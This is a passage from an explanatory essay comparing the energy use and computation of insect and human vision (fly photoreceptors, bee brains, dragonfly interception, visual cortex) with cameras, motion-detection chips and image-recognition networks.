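The camera's figure includes digitizing the signal and sending it off the chip, whereas a photoreceptor only has to send its signal to the next layer of cells. Some laboratory image sensors have used a few tens of picojoules per reading, mostly with few pixels and at low frame rates. At four bits per reading, their energy use per bit is within about a factor of ten of the fly's. But at 30 frames per second, each pixel delivers only about 120 bits per second, fewer than a fruit fly's photoreceptor.

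An event camera is better suited to fast changes. Each of its pixels stores a brightness level and sends a signal, called an event, when the light has risen or fallen from that level by a set fraction. In 2020, Thomas Finateu and colleagues at Prophesee and Sony described a 1,280 × 720-pixel event camera that draws 32 mW at 100,000 events a second and 84 mW at 300 million. The energy per event therefore falls from 320 nJ in a nearly still scene to 0.28 nJ in a very busy one.

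Converting events to bits is harder than converting pixel readings. Each event comes with an address of about 20 bits, but the sensor needs addresses only because its pixels share output wires. A photoreceptor has its own axon and needs no address, so the table doesn't count the address as information about the light. It counts only the event's sign (brighter or darker) and timing, which we roughly guess take ten bits.

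| Sensor | Power per photoreceptor or pixel | Energy per bit | Basis for the bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit-fly photoreceptor | 0.02 nW | 0.1 pJ | measured |
| Blowfly photoreceptor | 0.56 nW | 0.6 pJ | measured |
| Six pooled blowfly photoreceptors | 0.56 nW | 2 pJ | calculated upper limit on pooling |
| HM01B0 camera, 30 frames a second | 26 nW | 220 pJ | 4 bits per reading |
| Event camera, busy scene | 91 nW | 28 pJ | 10 bits per event |
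| Event camera, nearly still scene | 35 nW | 32,000 pJ | 10 bits per event |

In a still scene, an event camera uses a great deal of energy per event, because it keeps drawing idle power while producing almost no events. For a robot that has to react quickly, though, a frame camera of the same speed is the better comparison. At 1,000 frames a second and 870 pJ a reading, a frame camera would draw 870 nW per pixel, between 10 and 25 times as much as the event camera. Even so, an idle event pixel draws about 200 times as much power as a blowfly's photoreceptor in the dark.

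### Do flies see faster than these measurements suggest?

Random flicker may understate how much information a fly's eye can transmit. Mansour, Takalo and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour*, recorded from houseflies while a light flashed in bursts, imitating what a photoreceptor receives during a fly's quick turns, called saccades. Photoreceptors transmitted about 1,200 to 2,500 bits a second with the bursts, compared with 600 to 1,000 with random flicker. A microvillus needs a short time to recover after responding to a photon. Steady bright light leaves many microvilli unable to respond, and the dark gaps between bursts let them recover.

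The large monopolar cells, the next neurons in line, reached 2,500 to 4,100 bits a second. Each can transmit more information than a single photoreceptor because it combines signals from six. Their responses are also brief and sharp, which shifts the signal to higher frequencies, up to about 1,000 Hz, an effect Mansour and colleagues call high-frequency jumping. In separate tests, the quickest antenna movements came 13 milliseconds after a flash, less than half the duration of one frame on a camera running at 30 frames a second.

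The study also examined how photoreceptors move. When light strikes them, they contract and shift sideways by less than a micrometre, which moves and narrows the patch of the scene from which each one receives light. In the team's simulation, these movements reduced the information rate of the monopolar cells by about 10%, from 3,481 to 3,142 bits a second, but they sharpened the image. In recordings from real flies, two dots 0.7° apart could be distinguished when they emerged from behind an edge at 42° a second, although the eye's facets point in directions about 2.9° apart. At 168° a second, the dots had to be at least 1.4° apart.

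The bursts and the random flicker differed in contrast and average brightness as well as in pattern. The strongest bursts had a contrast of about 1.29, compared with 0.33 for the random flicker. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer asked whether the higher rates came from the bursts' natural pattern or simply from their higher contrast. Mansour and colleagues replied partly by citing earlier experiments in which photoreceptors did better with bursts than with other stimuli of similar brightness and bandwidth. Shannon's formula may also overstate the monopolar cells' rates by around 12%, because their responses to bursts don't have the bell-shaped distribution that the formula assumes. The flies also weren't making saccades; their heads were fixed, and they had no control over the light.

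The recordings provide little information about energy use. The same reviewer objected that the first version of the paper referred to energy-efficient coding without any measurement of ATP, ion currents or oxygen. The University of Sheffield's press release about the study, *Tiny insect brain discovery offers a blueprint*, suggests that it could lead to more energy-efficient robots and self-driving cars, but also gives no energy figure. If a housefly's photoreceptor used the same power as a blowfly's, 2,500 bits a second would lower the energy to about 0.2 pJ per bit. But bursts change the cell's voltage and resistance, and so probably its energy use. Niven and colleagues measured the resistance only in darkness and in steady light. Measuring it during bursts would largely resolve this uncertainty.

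### Dividing an eye between lenses and receptors

An eye also takes up space and has to be carried. In *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, Heras and Laughlin (2026) asked how an animal should divide a fixed amount of resources between lenses, which sharpen the image, and photoreceptors, which reduce its noise.

Their main measure of cost is volume, and it follows from the geometry of the eye. A compound eye is a curved shell with lenses on the outside and photoreceptors underneath. Its radius is the width of a lens divided by the angle between neighbouring facets in radians. In the sharpest part of a male blowfly's eye, the lenses are 37 µm wide and 1.07° apart, so the radius is about 1,980 µm. The lenses and the space in which they focus light take up the outer 99 µm, and the photoreceptors the next 340 µm. For each unit of solid angle,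 a layer has the volume

⅓ × (outer radius³ − inner radius³)

This gives 0.37 billion cubic micrometres for the optics and 1.0 billion for the photoreceptors, which therefore fill 73% of the eye. Across twelve eye regions from seven fly species, the photoreceptors' share ranged from 56% to 78%. In bees, dragonflies and a mantis it was mostly between 40% and 60%. The often-quoted range of 40–80% for insects active by day is therefore a share of volume, not of energy.

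Photoreceptors need this much room because, in daylight, the number of microvilli limits how well they can suppress noise. The best possible ratio of signal to noise, for a signal of contrast 1, is

½ × √(number of microvilli)

A fly's photoreceptor has about 230 microvilli per micrometre of length, so one that is 340 µm long has about 78,000, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 140. Doubling that ratio would take a photoreceptor four times as long. Wider lenses also increase the radius of the eye, unless the facets point further apart, which makes the image coarser.

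Heras and Laughlin modelled fly eyes and calculated how much information each permissible combination of lens width and photoreceptor length could capture for the same total volume. This total included the eye's physical volume and the photoreceptors' high energy use, converted into an equivalent volume of body tissue. In nearly all of the model eyes, the best design devoted more than half of the total to photoreceptors. Energy made up 25–50% of the total in the smallest eyes but only about 5% in the largest. Including energy also shortened the best photoreceptor by as much as 90%. The conversion from energy to volume is uncertain, since their estimates for the blowfly alone differ by a factor of four.

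An eye could have photoreceptors three times as long as another's, or lenses 40% wider, and still capture more than 95% of the possible information. A real eye can therefore easily come close to the maximum, so the models don't prove that evolution has produced the best design. Most real lenses were also somewhat wider, and the facets further apart, than the models predict. Heras and Laughlin accept that the eyes are not optimised for this measure of information, and argue only that their proportions help make them efficient.

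Compound eyes are an inefficient way to form an image. In the models, an eye with a single lens, like ours, gathers 10 to 100 times as much information for the same resources. Most cameras also have this layout, and they don't need deep receptors because silicon absorbs visible light within a few micrometres. Engineers have nevertheless built compound eyes for their wide view. A European team led by Dario Floreano presented one called CurvACE in 2013. It has 630 facets, weighs 1.75 g, takes up 2.2 cubic centimetres and draws up to 0.9 W, including its microcontrollers. A fruit fly's eye has slightly more facets. From the dimensions that Heras and Laughlin list, its volume is about 0.01 cubic millimetres, less than a 200,000th of CurvACE's. The fly eye's photoreceptors for motion vision use about 0.1 µW.

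### Detecting motion with a delay and a multiplication

A single photoreceptor can't detect which way something is moving, because its patch of the scene brightens the same way whether an edge arrives from the left or the right. Detecting direction requires comparing light at two or more points over time. In 1956, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a circuit for this, based on how beetles turned to follow moving patterns.

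Take two neighbouring points, A on the left and B on the right. The circuit delays the signal from A by a time τ and multiplies it by the undelayed signal from B. If a bright edge takes exactly τ to travel from A to B, the two signals reach the multiplier together and their product is large. If the edge moves the other way, they arrive 2τ apart, and for a brief signal the product is zero. A mirror-image circuit delays B instead, and the detector subtracts its output:

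output = A(t − τ) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − τ)

The output is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion. When the whole scene flickers, A and B are equal, so the two halves cancel.

The detector doesn't measure speed, however. For a pattern of smooth stripes with contrast C and width λ (one light and one dark stripe together), moving at speed v past two points separated by an angle Δφ, the average output is

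C² × sin(2πΔφ ÷ λ) × sin(2πvτ ÷ λ)

With Δφ = 5°, λ = 30° and τ = 50 milliseconds, the output peaks at 150° a second and falls to zero at 300° a second. Real circuits blur the signal over time instead of delaying it exactly, so their output declines more gradually. Doubling the contrast quadruples the output at any speed, and stripes narrower than 10° seem to move backwards. Insects make similar errors. Flies turn most strongly when a particular number of stripes passes per second, whatever the width of the stripes, and very fine stripes can make them turn the wrong way.

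Anatomists and physiologists have since found the neurons that do this in fruit flies. The monopolar cells pass the signal to separate pathways for brightening and darkening. T4 cells in the first pathway respond to moving bright edges, and T5 cells in the second respond to moving dark edges. Each image point has four types of T4 cell and four types of T5 cell, one for each of four directions of motion.

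Lukas Groschner, Alexander Borst and colleagues showed in 2022 how a T4 cell can multiply two input signals. One of its input neurons, Mi9, is active when a neighbouring point is dark. Mi9's transmitter keeps chloride channels open in the T4 cell, so current leaks away. When a bright edge reaches this point, it silences Mi9, the channels close, and the T4 cell's resistance rises. The edge then reaches the next point and activates another input, Mi1, which excites the T4 cell. Voltage is current times resistance, so the same current now produces a larger voltage change. An edge moving the other way activates Mi1 while the channels are still open, and much of the current leaks away.

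One stage later, large neurons that cover much of the visual field subtract motion signals for one direction from those for the opposite direction. T4 and T5 cells that respond to one direction excite these neurons, and those that respond to the opposite direction inhibit them through a relay. The large neurons' output therefore reflects how the image moves as a whole, which a flying animal or drone needs to know to steer.

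We estimate that the same calculation takes about 20,000 times as much power on a microcontroller as in a fruit fly. The fly's two eyes have about 1,500 image points. With detectors for two axes at each point, about five arithmetic steps per detector and 200 updates a second, the calculation takes 3 million steps a second. At three clock cycles a step, the Crazyflie's STM32F4 would use about 5 mW for this, not counting the camera or the energy to keep the chip switched on. In the fly, roughly 20 neurons per image point take part. If each uses as much power as the average cell in the fly's brain, about 8 pW, the whole circuit runs on about 0.24 µW. Most of the gap comes from running the calculation as a program, since dedicated circuits using 1 pJ a step would need only 3 µW for the arithmetic.

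### Moravec's count for the human retina

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, made a similar estimate for people. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he took each of them to report whether there is an edge or a movement in its patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and he judged that the retina processes about ten images a second:

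1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

In the usual unit of the time, this is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

Later research supports the figure for the number of optic nerve fibres, which varies between people from about 0.7 to 1.5 million. It gives less support to the idea that they all signal edges and movements. Primates have around 20 types of ganglion cell, the neurons whose axons form the optic nerve, and some signal colour or the overall level of daylight. But the most common type makes a fairly simple comparison between a point and its surroundings, so Moravec's description is reasonable for most of the fibres.

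Ten images a second is too slow to follow fast changes. People can see flicker up to about 60 Hz in bright light, so a program would have to update its results at least 100 times a second. But ten is about right as a measure of information. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings in guinea pigs, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain, or one bit for each of Moravec's detections.

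The figure of 100 instructions is the weakest factor. It is enough for finding an edge, since comparing a pixel with a 5 × 5 neighbourhood takes 25 MACs, but predicting what real ganglion cells do takes far more. In 2016, Lane McIntosh, Stephen Baccus and colleagues trained a network to predict how a salamander's retina responds to natural scenes. Its first layer has eight filters, each covering 15 × 15 pixels and 40 moments in time, or 72,000 MACs in total for each position in the image. If every fibre needed that many MACs 100 times a second, matching the human retina would take about 7 trillion MACs a second.

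That estimate is probably much too high. Neighbouring ganglion cells could share most of the filters, and a network with a running memory would not have to reprocess all 40 moments at every step. The estimates for a single cortical neuron fell more than a thousandfold for a similar reason. A robot also may not need an exact copy of the retina's output. Moravec's figure is reasonable for a program that finds edges and motion ten times a second, but too low for one that replaces a retina.

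Whether the retina beats a chip on energy depends on which count we use. A human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is about a quarter of a millimetre thick, so it weighs nearly 0.3 g. At the brain's average of 14 mW per gram, it would use about 4 mW, and since retinal tissue is unusually active, 4 to 10 mW seems a fair range. (Moravec gave the retina's area as less than one square centimetre, an error that matters because he went on to scale his figure up to the whole brain by size.)

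| Computation | Hardware | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human retina | living tissue | 4–10 mW |
| 1 billion instructions a second | microcontroller, 0.6 nJ each | 600 mW |
| 1 billion operations a second | dedicated circuit, 1 pJ each | 1 mW |
| 7 trillion MACs a second | dedicated circuit, 1 pJ each | 7,000 mW |

A dedicated circuit could already do the retina's work on less power than the retina if Moravec's count is right, but it would need around a thousand times the retina's power if the highest count is right. The table's rows for machines also leave out the camera and idle power.

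### Retinas and motion detectors in silicon

Some engineers have built the retina's processing into the sensor. In the silicon retina that Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built in the late 1980s, a grid of resistors averaged the light around each pixel, and the pixel's output was the difference between its own light level and that average. The currents in the grid did the calculation, without a program or a stored image.

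Kareem Zaghloul and Kwabena Boahen went further in 2004 with a chip that imitates four types of ganglion cell. It has 5,760 light sensors and 3,600 ganglion cells, and draws 62.7 mW when each cell fires 45 times a second. This is about 17 µW per ganglion cell, a few thousand times the 4 to 10 nW per ganglion cell in a human retina. The retina also has about 100 photoreceptors for each ganglion cell, while the chip has fewer than two. However, the chip's smallest features are 350 nanometres across, which is very coarse by today's standards.

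Event cameras developed from this work, but they kept only the response to change. An early 128 × 128-pixel model from 2008 drew 23 mW, or 1.4 µW per pixel. In the 2020 sensor, a pixel that detects almost no change draws a fortieth of that.

Their events suit a different kind of motion detector. In *Finding the gap* (2024), Thorben Schoepe, Elisabetta Chicca and colleagues used one called a time difference encoder. An event at the first point leaves a trace that fades over some milliseconds. An event at the second point then triggers a burst of spikes, which lasts longer if the trace has faded less. As in Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector, the result depends on the order and timing of two signals, but the unit calculates nothing until an event arrives. The team's robot used these detectors to steer towards parts of the scene with little apparent motion, and it avoided obstacles and passed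 through gaps.

An older chip, whose power was measured, is a closer match to the fly. Reid Harrison described it in 2005 as a collision-warning sensor that detects an expanding image. It has 16 × 16 motion detectors, each covering two axes, with light sensors on the same chip. The whole chip draws 140 µW, or 0.55 µW per image point. By the estimates above, the STM32F4 would need about 3.6 µW per point, excluding the camera. A fruit fly uses about 0.3 nW per point, including its six photoreceptors, or about 2,000 times less than Harrison's chip.

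## Recognising objects

Two photographs of the same kind of flower can differ in almost every pixel, so recognising an object takes more than detecting edges and motion. Artificial networks now recognise objects well enough that researchers can give them nearly the same tests as animals. The most detailed comparison is with honeybees.

### Bees that match pictures

In 2004, Shaowu Zhang, Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues trained honeybees to fly through a maze with three chambers. On its way into the second chamber, a bee passed a sample picture. The bee could then see four pictures on the far wall of the third chamber, each with a tube. Only the tube at the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers kept moving that picture so that the bees couldn't memorise its place, and they ruled out the use of smell with a control test in which all four pictures were identical.

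The four training pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. In tests after three days and about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees picked the picture identical to the sample about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the hardest test, all four options were new, and the bees had to pick the one of the same kind as the sample. They again scored about 60%, although nobody had trained them to match pictures by kind.

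Eleni Shor, then an intern at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared this result with machine learning in a 2021 post, *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* Shor wanted to test the assumption, made in some forecasts of AI progress, that a machine needs about as much computing as a brain to match it at a task.

The bees' task resembles few-shot classification, in which a network sees a few labelled examples of each new class and then sorts further pictures. Shor estimated from the size of the maze and the sharpness of a bee's eye that each option looked to the bee like a picture of 20 × 20 pixels. The closest standard test was CIFAR-FS, which has pictures of 32 × 32 pixels from 100 classes. It usually gives a network five classes to choose from, with one example of each. Shor used a simple model of guessing to convert the bees' score of 60% with four options to about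 55% with five.

Published networks scored between 70% and 90%. Shor chose the weakest, which scored 72.8% and came from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). It uses a deep network called ResNet-12 to turn each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and a simple classifier then uses those numbers to find boundaries between the classes. Lee and colleagues trained it on at least 60,000 practice tasks of the same form.

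### Counting operations on both sides

Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a bee's brain is worth. Shor asked how many a computer would need to simulate its signalling, and borrowed the values for each neuron and synapse from estimates for humans:

operations per second = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike + neurons × operations per neuron per second

A billion synapses, at 0.3 spikes a second and 10 operations per spike, need 3 billion operations a second. A million neurons, at 10,000 operations a second each, need another 10 billion. Shor counted only a third of the total, for the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures important for learning, and assumed that a choice takes five seconds. This gives about 20 billion operations per choice. Shor estimated that the network needs 20 million operations per picture and concluded that it matched the bees with about a thousandth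 of the computing.

Shor's operation count for the network is too low. Shor had no count for ResNet-12, and scaled one from a related network, ResNet-18, by the number of layers and pixels. ResNet-18 shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width before most of its layers process it, while the ResNet-12 that Lee and colleagues describe processes the picture at full size in its first three layers. Its layers perform about 523 million MACs per picture in total. Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024), in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, list 525 million for the same type of network. At two operations per MAC, that is about a billion operations, 50 times Shor's figure, which reduces the network's advantage from 1,000-fold to about 20-fold.

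Even that figure may overstate the network's advantage. Shor counted the processing of one picture, because the network has already processed its examples by then. A bee in the maze has to take in the sample and four options, which would take the network five passes and reduce its advantage to only fourfold.

The bee's figure could be wrong by far more. The lowest and highest values in the human estimates give its brain between 200 million and a trillion operations a second. The five seconds are also a guess. Zhang and colleagues' timings suggest that a whole visit took up to half a minute, but they don't show how much of that time the bee spent deciding.

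### How much of the bee's brain to count

In the discussion of the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that a network trained for a single task should beat an animal that evolved to do many. Bees also use their eyes to judge motion and depth, and they can probably handle kinds of pictures on which the network would fail. They may also fly elsewhere even when they know the right answer. Shah guessed that these points together justified an adjustment of about 50 times in the bee's favour, which would have cut Shor's original ratio to 20. Dividing the corrected ratio, which is also 20, by the same factor makes the bee more than twice as efficient as the network.

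Shor agreed that the bee's other abilities probably biased the comparison more than anything else, but did not know how to correct for them. When another participant doubted that bees handle abstract shapes well, Shor cited an experiment in which bees sorted simple figures by symmetry with about 85% accuracy. Shah's point about motivation is harder to assess. The bees did no better at finding an identical picture than at matching pictures by category, so something other than learning the categories must have limited them. Shor thought the limit was the coarse view from the second chamber.

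The test pictures also differed. Shor considered the bees' pictures slightly harder because two of the four classes were similar-looking flowers. One commenter wondered whether anyone could solve such a task at so low a resolution, and Shor replied that the best networks reached about 90% on CIFAR-FS. Others objected that the comparison leaves out training, which takes most of a network's computing. In the post, Shor had suggested that training is more like evolution than like a bee's learning in its lifetime, which is closer to what a trained model learns while running.

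One commenter argued that only a small part of the bee's visual system does the sorting. Shor had also considered this and tried shares of 0.3–10%, the range that a study of human vision uses for the visual cortex. The table applies these shares to the mushroom bodies. Each ratio is the bee's operations for one choice divided by the network's operations for one picture.

| Part of the brain counted | Bee's operations per choice | Ratio, Shor's count for the network | Ratio, corrected count |
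| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole brain | 65 billion | 3,250 | 62 |
| Mushroom bodies | 20 billion | 1,000 | 19 |
| 10% of mushroom bodies | 2 billion | 100 | 2 |
| 1% of mushroom bodies | 200 million | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.3% of mushroom bodies | 60 million | 3 | 0.06 |

By Shor's count, the network needed fewer operations than the bee even at the smallest share of the mushroom bodies. With the corrected count, the bee needs fewer once the share falls below about 5%. But Shor left out the optic lobes, which process the image before it reaches the mushroom bodies, although the network's first layers do similar work. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether bees or networks need fewer operations. It does suggest that they are within a few orders of magnitude of each other, which is roughly what Shor set out to check.

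### Matching a network to the visual cortex

The same reasoning has a longer history for human vision. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes an investigation for which he consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One of them, in the full report for Open Philanthropy, looks for a part of the brain whose job a network can already do, and scales up:

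operations per second for the brain = operations per image × images per second × correction ÷ share of the brain doing comparable work

Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, which labels photographs from a list of 1,000 options. Its top five labels include the correct one 95% of the time, and it performs about a billion operations per photograph. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10 billion operations a second to match their speed.

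The correction allows for what people do better. Carlsmith used 10 for the finer detail that the eye supplies, 100 for a much larger network that copes better with unusual photographs, and 1,000 to allow for further improvement, a number he says he "basically just pulled" out of thin air. For the share, he assumed that between 1% of V1, the first area of the visual cortex, and 10% of the whole visual cortex does work comparable to the network's. In his middle case, 1% of the visual cortex is 0.01–0.1% of the brain's neurons:

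10^9 × 10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second

Across all his cases, the result runs from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

The premise that such a share exists is weak. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. There may be no right answer, not even a very small fraction, because the two work so differently.

Recordings from the cortex partly support the match. In one study of monkeys, a network trained to label images could explain about half of the V1 activity that depended on the picture. But the picture accounted for less than 15% of the variation in spiking in nearly half of the recorded neurons, and for 28% on average in the others. Carlsmith estimates that such networks explain at least 7% of V1's activity. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to images also carry signals about the animal's movements. A network can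 also predict a neuron's activity without performing the same function as the neuron.

As with the single cortical neuron, the size of a network that predicts the cortex's responses is a poor guide to how much computing the cortex needs. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues, in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers to predict how neurons in V4, a later visual area, respond to images. They then found networks 5,000 times smaller, with about 12,000 numbers, that predicted the responses about as well.

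The comparison also depends on the choice of network. An online essay, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, matches V1 with CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6 trillion operations per image. That is 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2 uses, and it raises the accuracy of the network's best guess from 80% to about 91%. The essay concludes that the match fails anyway, because the visual system also combines the blurred glimpses between eye movements, follows motion and builds something like a three-dimensional model of the scene.

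### Energy per picture

Wibowo and colleagues measured the energy that the GAP9, the 50 mW chip for small robots, uses to process small pictures. They trained networks on a server to recognise 60 classes from CIFAR100, the collection from which CIFAR-FS is drawn. The chip then learned 40 more classes from five pictures of each.

Classifying a picture used 2.1 to 4.4 mJ, depending on network size, at a power of about 44 mW. Learning a new class used 11 to 23 mJ. Accuracy fell from 77–82% with 60 classes to 51–55% with all 100, and averaged 62–67%.

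A honeybee's brain, at 7 to 15 µW, uses 35 to 75 µJ in the five seconds that Shor allowed for a choice. The chip uses roughly 30 to 130 times as much for one picture, and five times that if it has to process a sample and four options. The chip's task was harder, with up to 100 classes instead of four, but the bee's brain was also controlling the bee's flight. These figures exclude the bee's eyes and the robot's camera. One frame from the HM01B0 camera takes about 67 µJ, about as much as the bee's whole brain uses in the five seconds.

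The network probably needs fewer operations than the bee's whole brain, but the chip needs far more energy. If Shor's count is right, the bee's brain performs about 10^15 operations per joule, at least 100 times as many as a B200 GPU at its 4-bit peak. The count looks too high, because it would also mean that the bee's brain performs far more operations per joule than the human brain.

Larger chips are usually tested with ResNet-50 instead, a network that sorts photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) gives its accuracy as about 75%. In the industry benchmark MLPerf, Nvidia's AGX Orin module, tuned for efficiency, has classified roughly 150 pictures per joule, or about 7 mJ per picture. It processes pictures in batches, so a robot with a single camera would use more energy per picture.

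IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, stores all of a network's weights beside its arithmetic circuits. The review *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports that NorthPole classifies 571 pictures per joule with ResNet-50, five times as many as Nvidia's H100. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion MACs per picture, so NorthPole's 1.75 mJ per picture works out to about 0.4 pJ per MAC, compared with 30 to 80 pJ on the GAP9.

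### What recognition takes in a human brain

Nobody can measure the energy a person's brain uses for recognition alone, so we have to estimate the energy per image from the power of the tissue and the speed of recognition. The essay on CoAtNet-7 estimates that V1 uses 0.18 W, or 18 mJ per image at ten images a second, but V1 can't recognise an object by itself. Visual areas make up about a fifth of the human cortex, which uses perhaps 15 of the brain's 20 W, so the whole visual cortex uses about 3 W, or 300 mJ per image. The whole brain uses 2 J in the same tenth of a second, which is the upper limit for any task of that length. If we counted only the 1% of the visual cortex in Carlsmith's middle case, the estimate would be 3 mJ per image.

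| System | Task | Energy per image | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeybee's brain | four options, 60% correct | 0.035–0.075 mJ | estimated, five seconds per choice |
| GAP9 | 60 to 100 classes, 62–67% correct | 2.1–4.4 mJ | measured |
| NorthPole | 1,000 classes, about 75% correct | 1.75 mJ | measured |
| AGX Orin | 1,000 classes, about 75% correct | about 7 mJ | measured, in batches |
| CoAtNet-7 | 1,000 classes, about 91% correct | 1,300 mJ | calculated at 2 trillion operations per joule |
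| Human V1 | ten familiar images a second | 18 mJ | estimated |
| Human visual cortex | ten familiar images a second | 300 mJ | estimated |

NorthPole uses about a tenth of V1's energy per image and less than a hundredth of the visual cortex's. A MAC on the chip takes at least as much energy as a synaptic operation, but the visual cortex performs far more operations. In a tenth of a second it performs between 1 and 10 trillion, hundreds or thousands of times as many as ResNet-50's 4 billion MACs. These operations also cover depth, motion and the positions of everything in view, which a label doesn't include. Networks that do more of this work also use more energy. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and outlines several objects in a picture, needs 300 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2.

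The comparison also depends on accuracy. By the essay's calculation, CoAtNet-7's higher accuracy raises its energy use above that of the visual cortex. People can recognise ten images a second only when the things in them are familiar. A researcher who labelled photographs using the networks' 1,000 classes, which include over a hundred breeds of dog, took about a minute for each, and his brain used about 1,200 J in that time. His five guesses included the right label 94.9% of the time, about as often as EfficientNet-B2's. Machines therefore already use less energy than people to sort ordinary photographs into a fixed list of classes, unless we count only a very small part of the brain.

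### Where people still see better

Networks can also be more accurate than people when the pictures resemble those the networks trained on. In a 2018 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks the same pictures, but the people saw each one for only a fifth of a second. The networks scored at least five percentage points higher on undistorted pictures, while the people generally did better on distorted ones.

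Unusual views also made image-recognition networks less accurate. In 2019, they scored 40–45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects lying on their sides or in the wrong room, than on standard tests. Within a year, a much larger network included the right label among its best five guesses for 80% of the ObjectNet photographs.

More training has closed part of the remaining gap. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Ben Lonnqvist, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues broke the outlines of objects into short, separate strokes. The 50 people in the study still recognised most objects from very few strokes. They also tested more than 1,000 networks. Most barely did better than chance, and only those trained on billions of images came close to human performance.

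General models that answer questions about pictures can name almost any common object, but they sometimes report what usually appears in a picture instead of what is there. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (An Vo, Anh Totti Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with altered pictures, such as an animal with an extra leg or a sports logo with an extra stripe. Leading models counted correctly in the original pictures, but only about 17% of the time in the altered ones. In January 2026, the benchmark *BabyVision* tested basic visual skills that need little language, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults scored 94% on average, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored just under 50%. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller now.

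These general models also use far more energy than NorthPole uses to pick a label. Much of their computation goes to reading and writing text. A 100-word answer takes 30 J at 0.3 J a word, the figure for Qwen 3 32B in large batches. If a person looks at a picture for a second and a half before answering, their whole brain uses about the same amount of energy in that time.

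## Tracking and intercepting moving targets

To catch a fly, a dragonfly has to notice a speck moving across the sky, decide whether it can catch the speck, and reach the place where the speck will be a fraction of a second later. It doesn't need to know what kind of insect it is chasing. Biologists have identified some of the neurons that do this, and engineers have built machines that do parts of it.

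### How often dragonflies catch their prey

Dragonflies' often-quoted 95% capture rate applies only to easy prey. In *Capture Success and Efficiency of Dragonflies Pursuing Different Types of Prey* (2013), Combes, Salcedo and colleagues released insects 15–30 cm from perched dragonflies in a large greenhouse. They counted a pursuit as successful if the dragonfly was chewing when it returned to its perch. The table pools their results for four dragonfly species.

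| Prey | Length | Pursuits | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit flies | 2–3 mm | 287 | 94% |
| Mosquitoes | 2.5–7 mm | 117 | 74% |
| Houseflies | 6–7 mm | 40 | 63% |
| Deerflies | 7–10 mm | 36 | 33% |

These rates leave out the insects that the dragonflies ignored. *A Biologically Inspired Approach to Interception* (Chance, 2020) makes the same point about the 90–95% rates reported in the wild, where dragonflies choose what to chase.

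In *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, Lin and Leonardo (2017) moved a small bead over perched dragonflies to study which targets they chase. In 165 trials, the dragonflies stayed perched 61 times, took off but gave up 65 times, and came within 3 cm of the bead 39 times. They mostly took off when the ratio of the bead's apparent size to its apparent speed fell within a certain range. For example, a 2 mm bead moving at 1 m/s, 40 cm away, spans about 0.29° and crosses the view at about 140° per second. At twice the distance, both values would halve, but their ratio would still be 2 milliseconds, the time the bead takes to move its own length. A dragonfly can therefore use the ratio to reject large, slow objects without knowing their distance.

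### From the eye to the wings

In the sharpest part of a dragonfly's eye, neighbouring facets point 0.24° apart, according to the review *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. This spacing is about 20 times finer than in a fruit fly, but typical prey still covers only one to three facets.

As a small dark insect passes, each point it crosses in the image dims and then brightens almost at once. In a common model of how neurons detect this, a circuit multiplies the brightening by a delayed copy of the dimming, much as Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector multiplies signals from two neighbouring points. Inhibition from the surrounding points suppresses the response to long edges and large objects. In the lobula, the third processing region behind the eye, neurons called small target motion detectors respond best to objects less than 3° across. *Preattentive facilitation of target trajectories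 in a dragonfly visual neuron* (Lancer, Evans and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from one of these neurons, which responds to only one of two targets at a time, and responds more strongly to a target that has been moving along a continuous path.

Eight pairs of large neurons then carry the signal through the neck. *Eight pairs of descending visual neurons in the dragonfly* (Gonzalez-Bellido, Peng and colleagues, 2012) showed that these 16 cells together encode the prey's direction accurately through all 360°. Each cell fires most for its preferred direction. If we draw an arrow in that direction for each cell, with a length proportional to the increase in its firing rate, the sum of the arrows points in the prey's direction. For example, if a cell preferring "right" fires 30 extra spikes a second and one preferring "up" fires 40, the sum points 53° above the horizontal.

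Biologists have not yet shown that the small-target neurons connect directly to these 16 cells. The axons of the 16 cells reach all three nerve centres in the thorax, where they probably contact the motor neurons of both pairs of wings, according to *Integration of Small- and Wide-Field Visual Features in Target-Selective Descending Neurons*.

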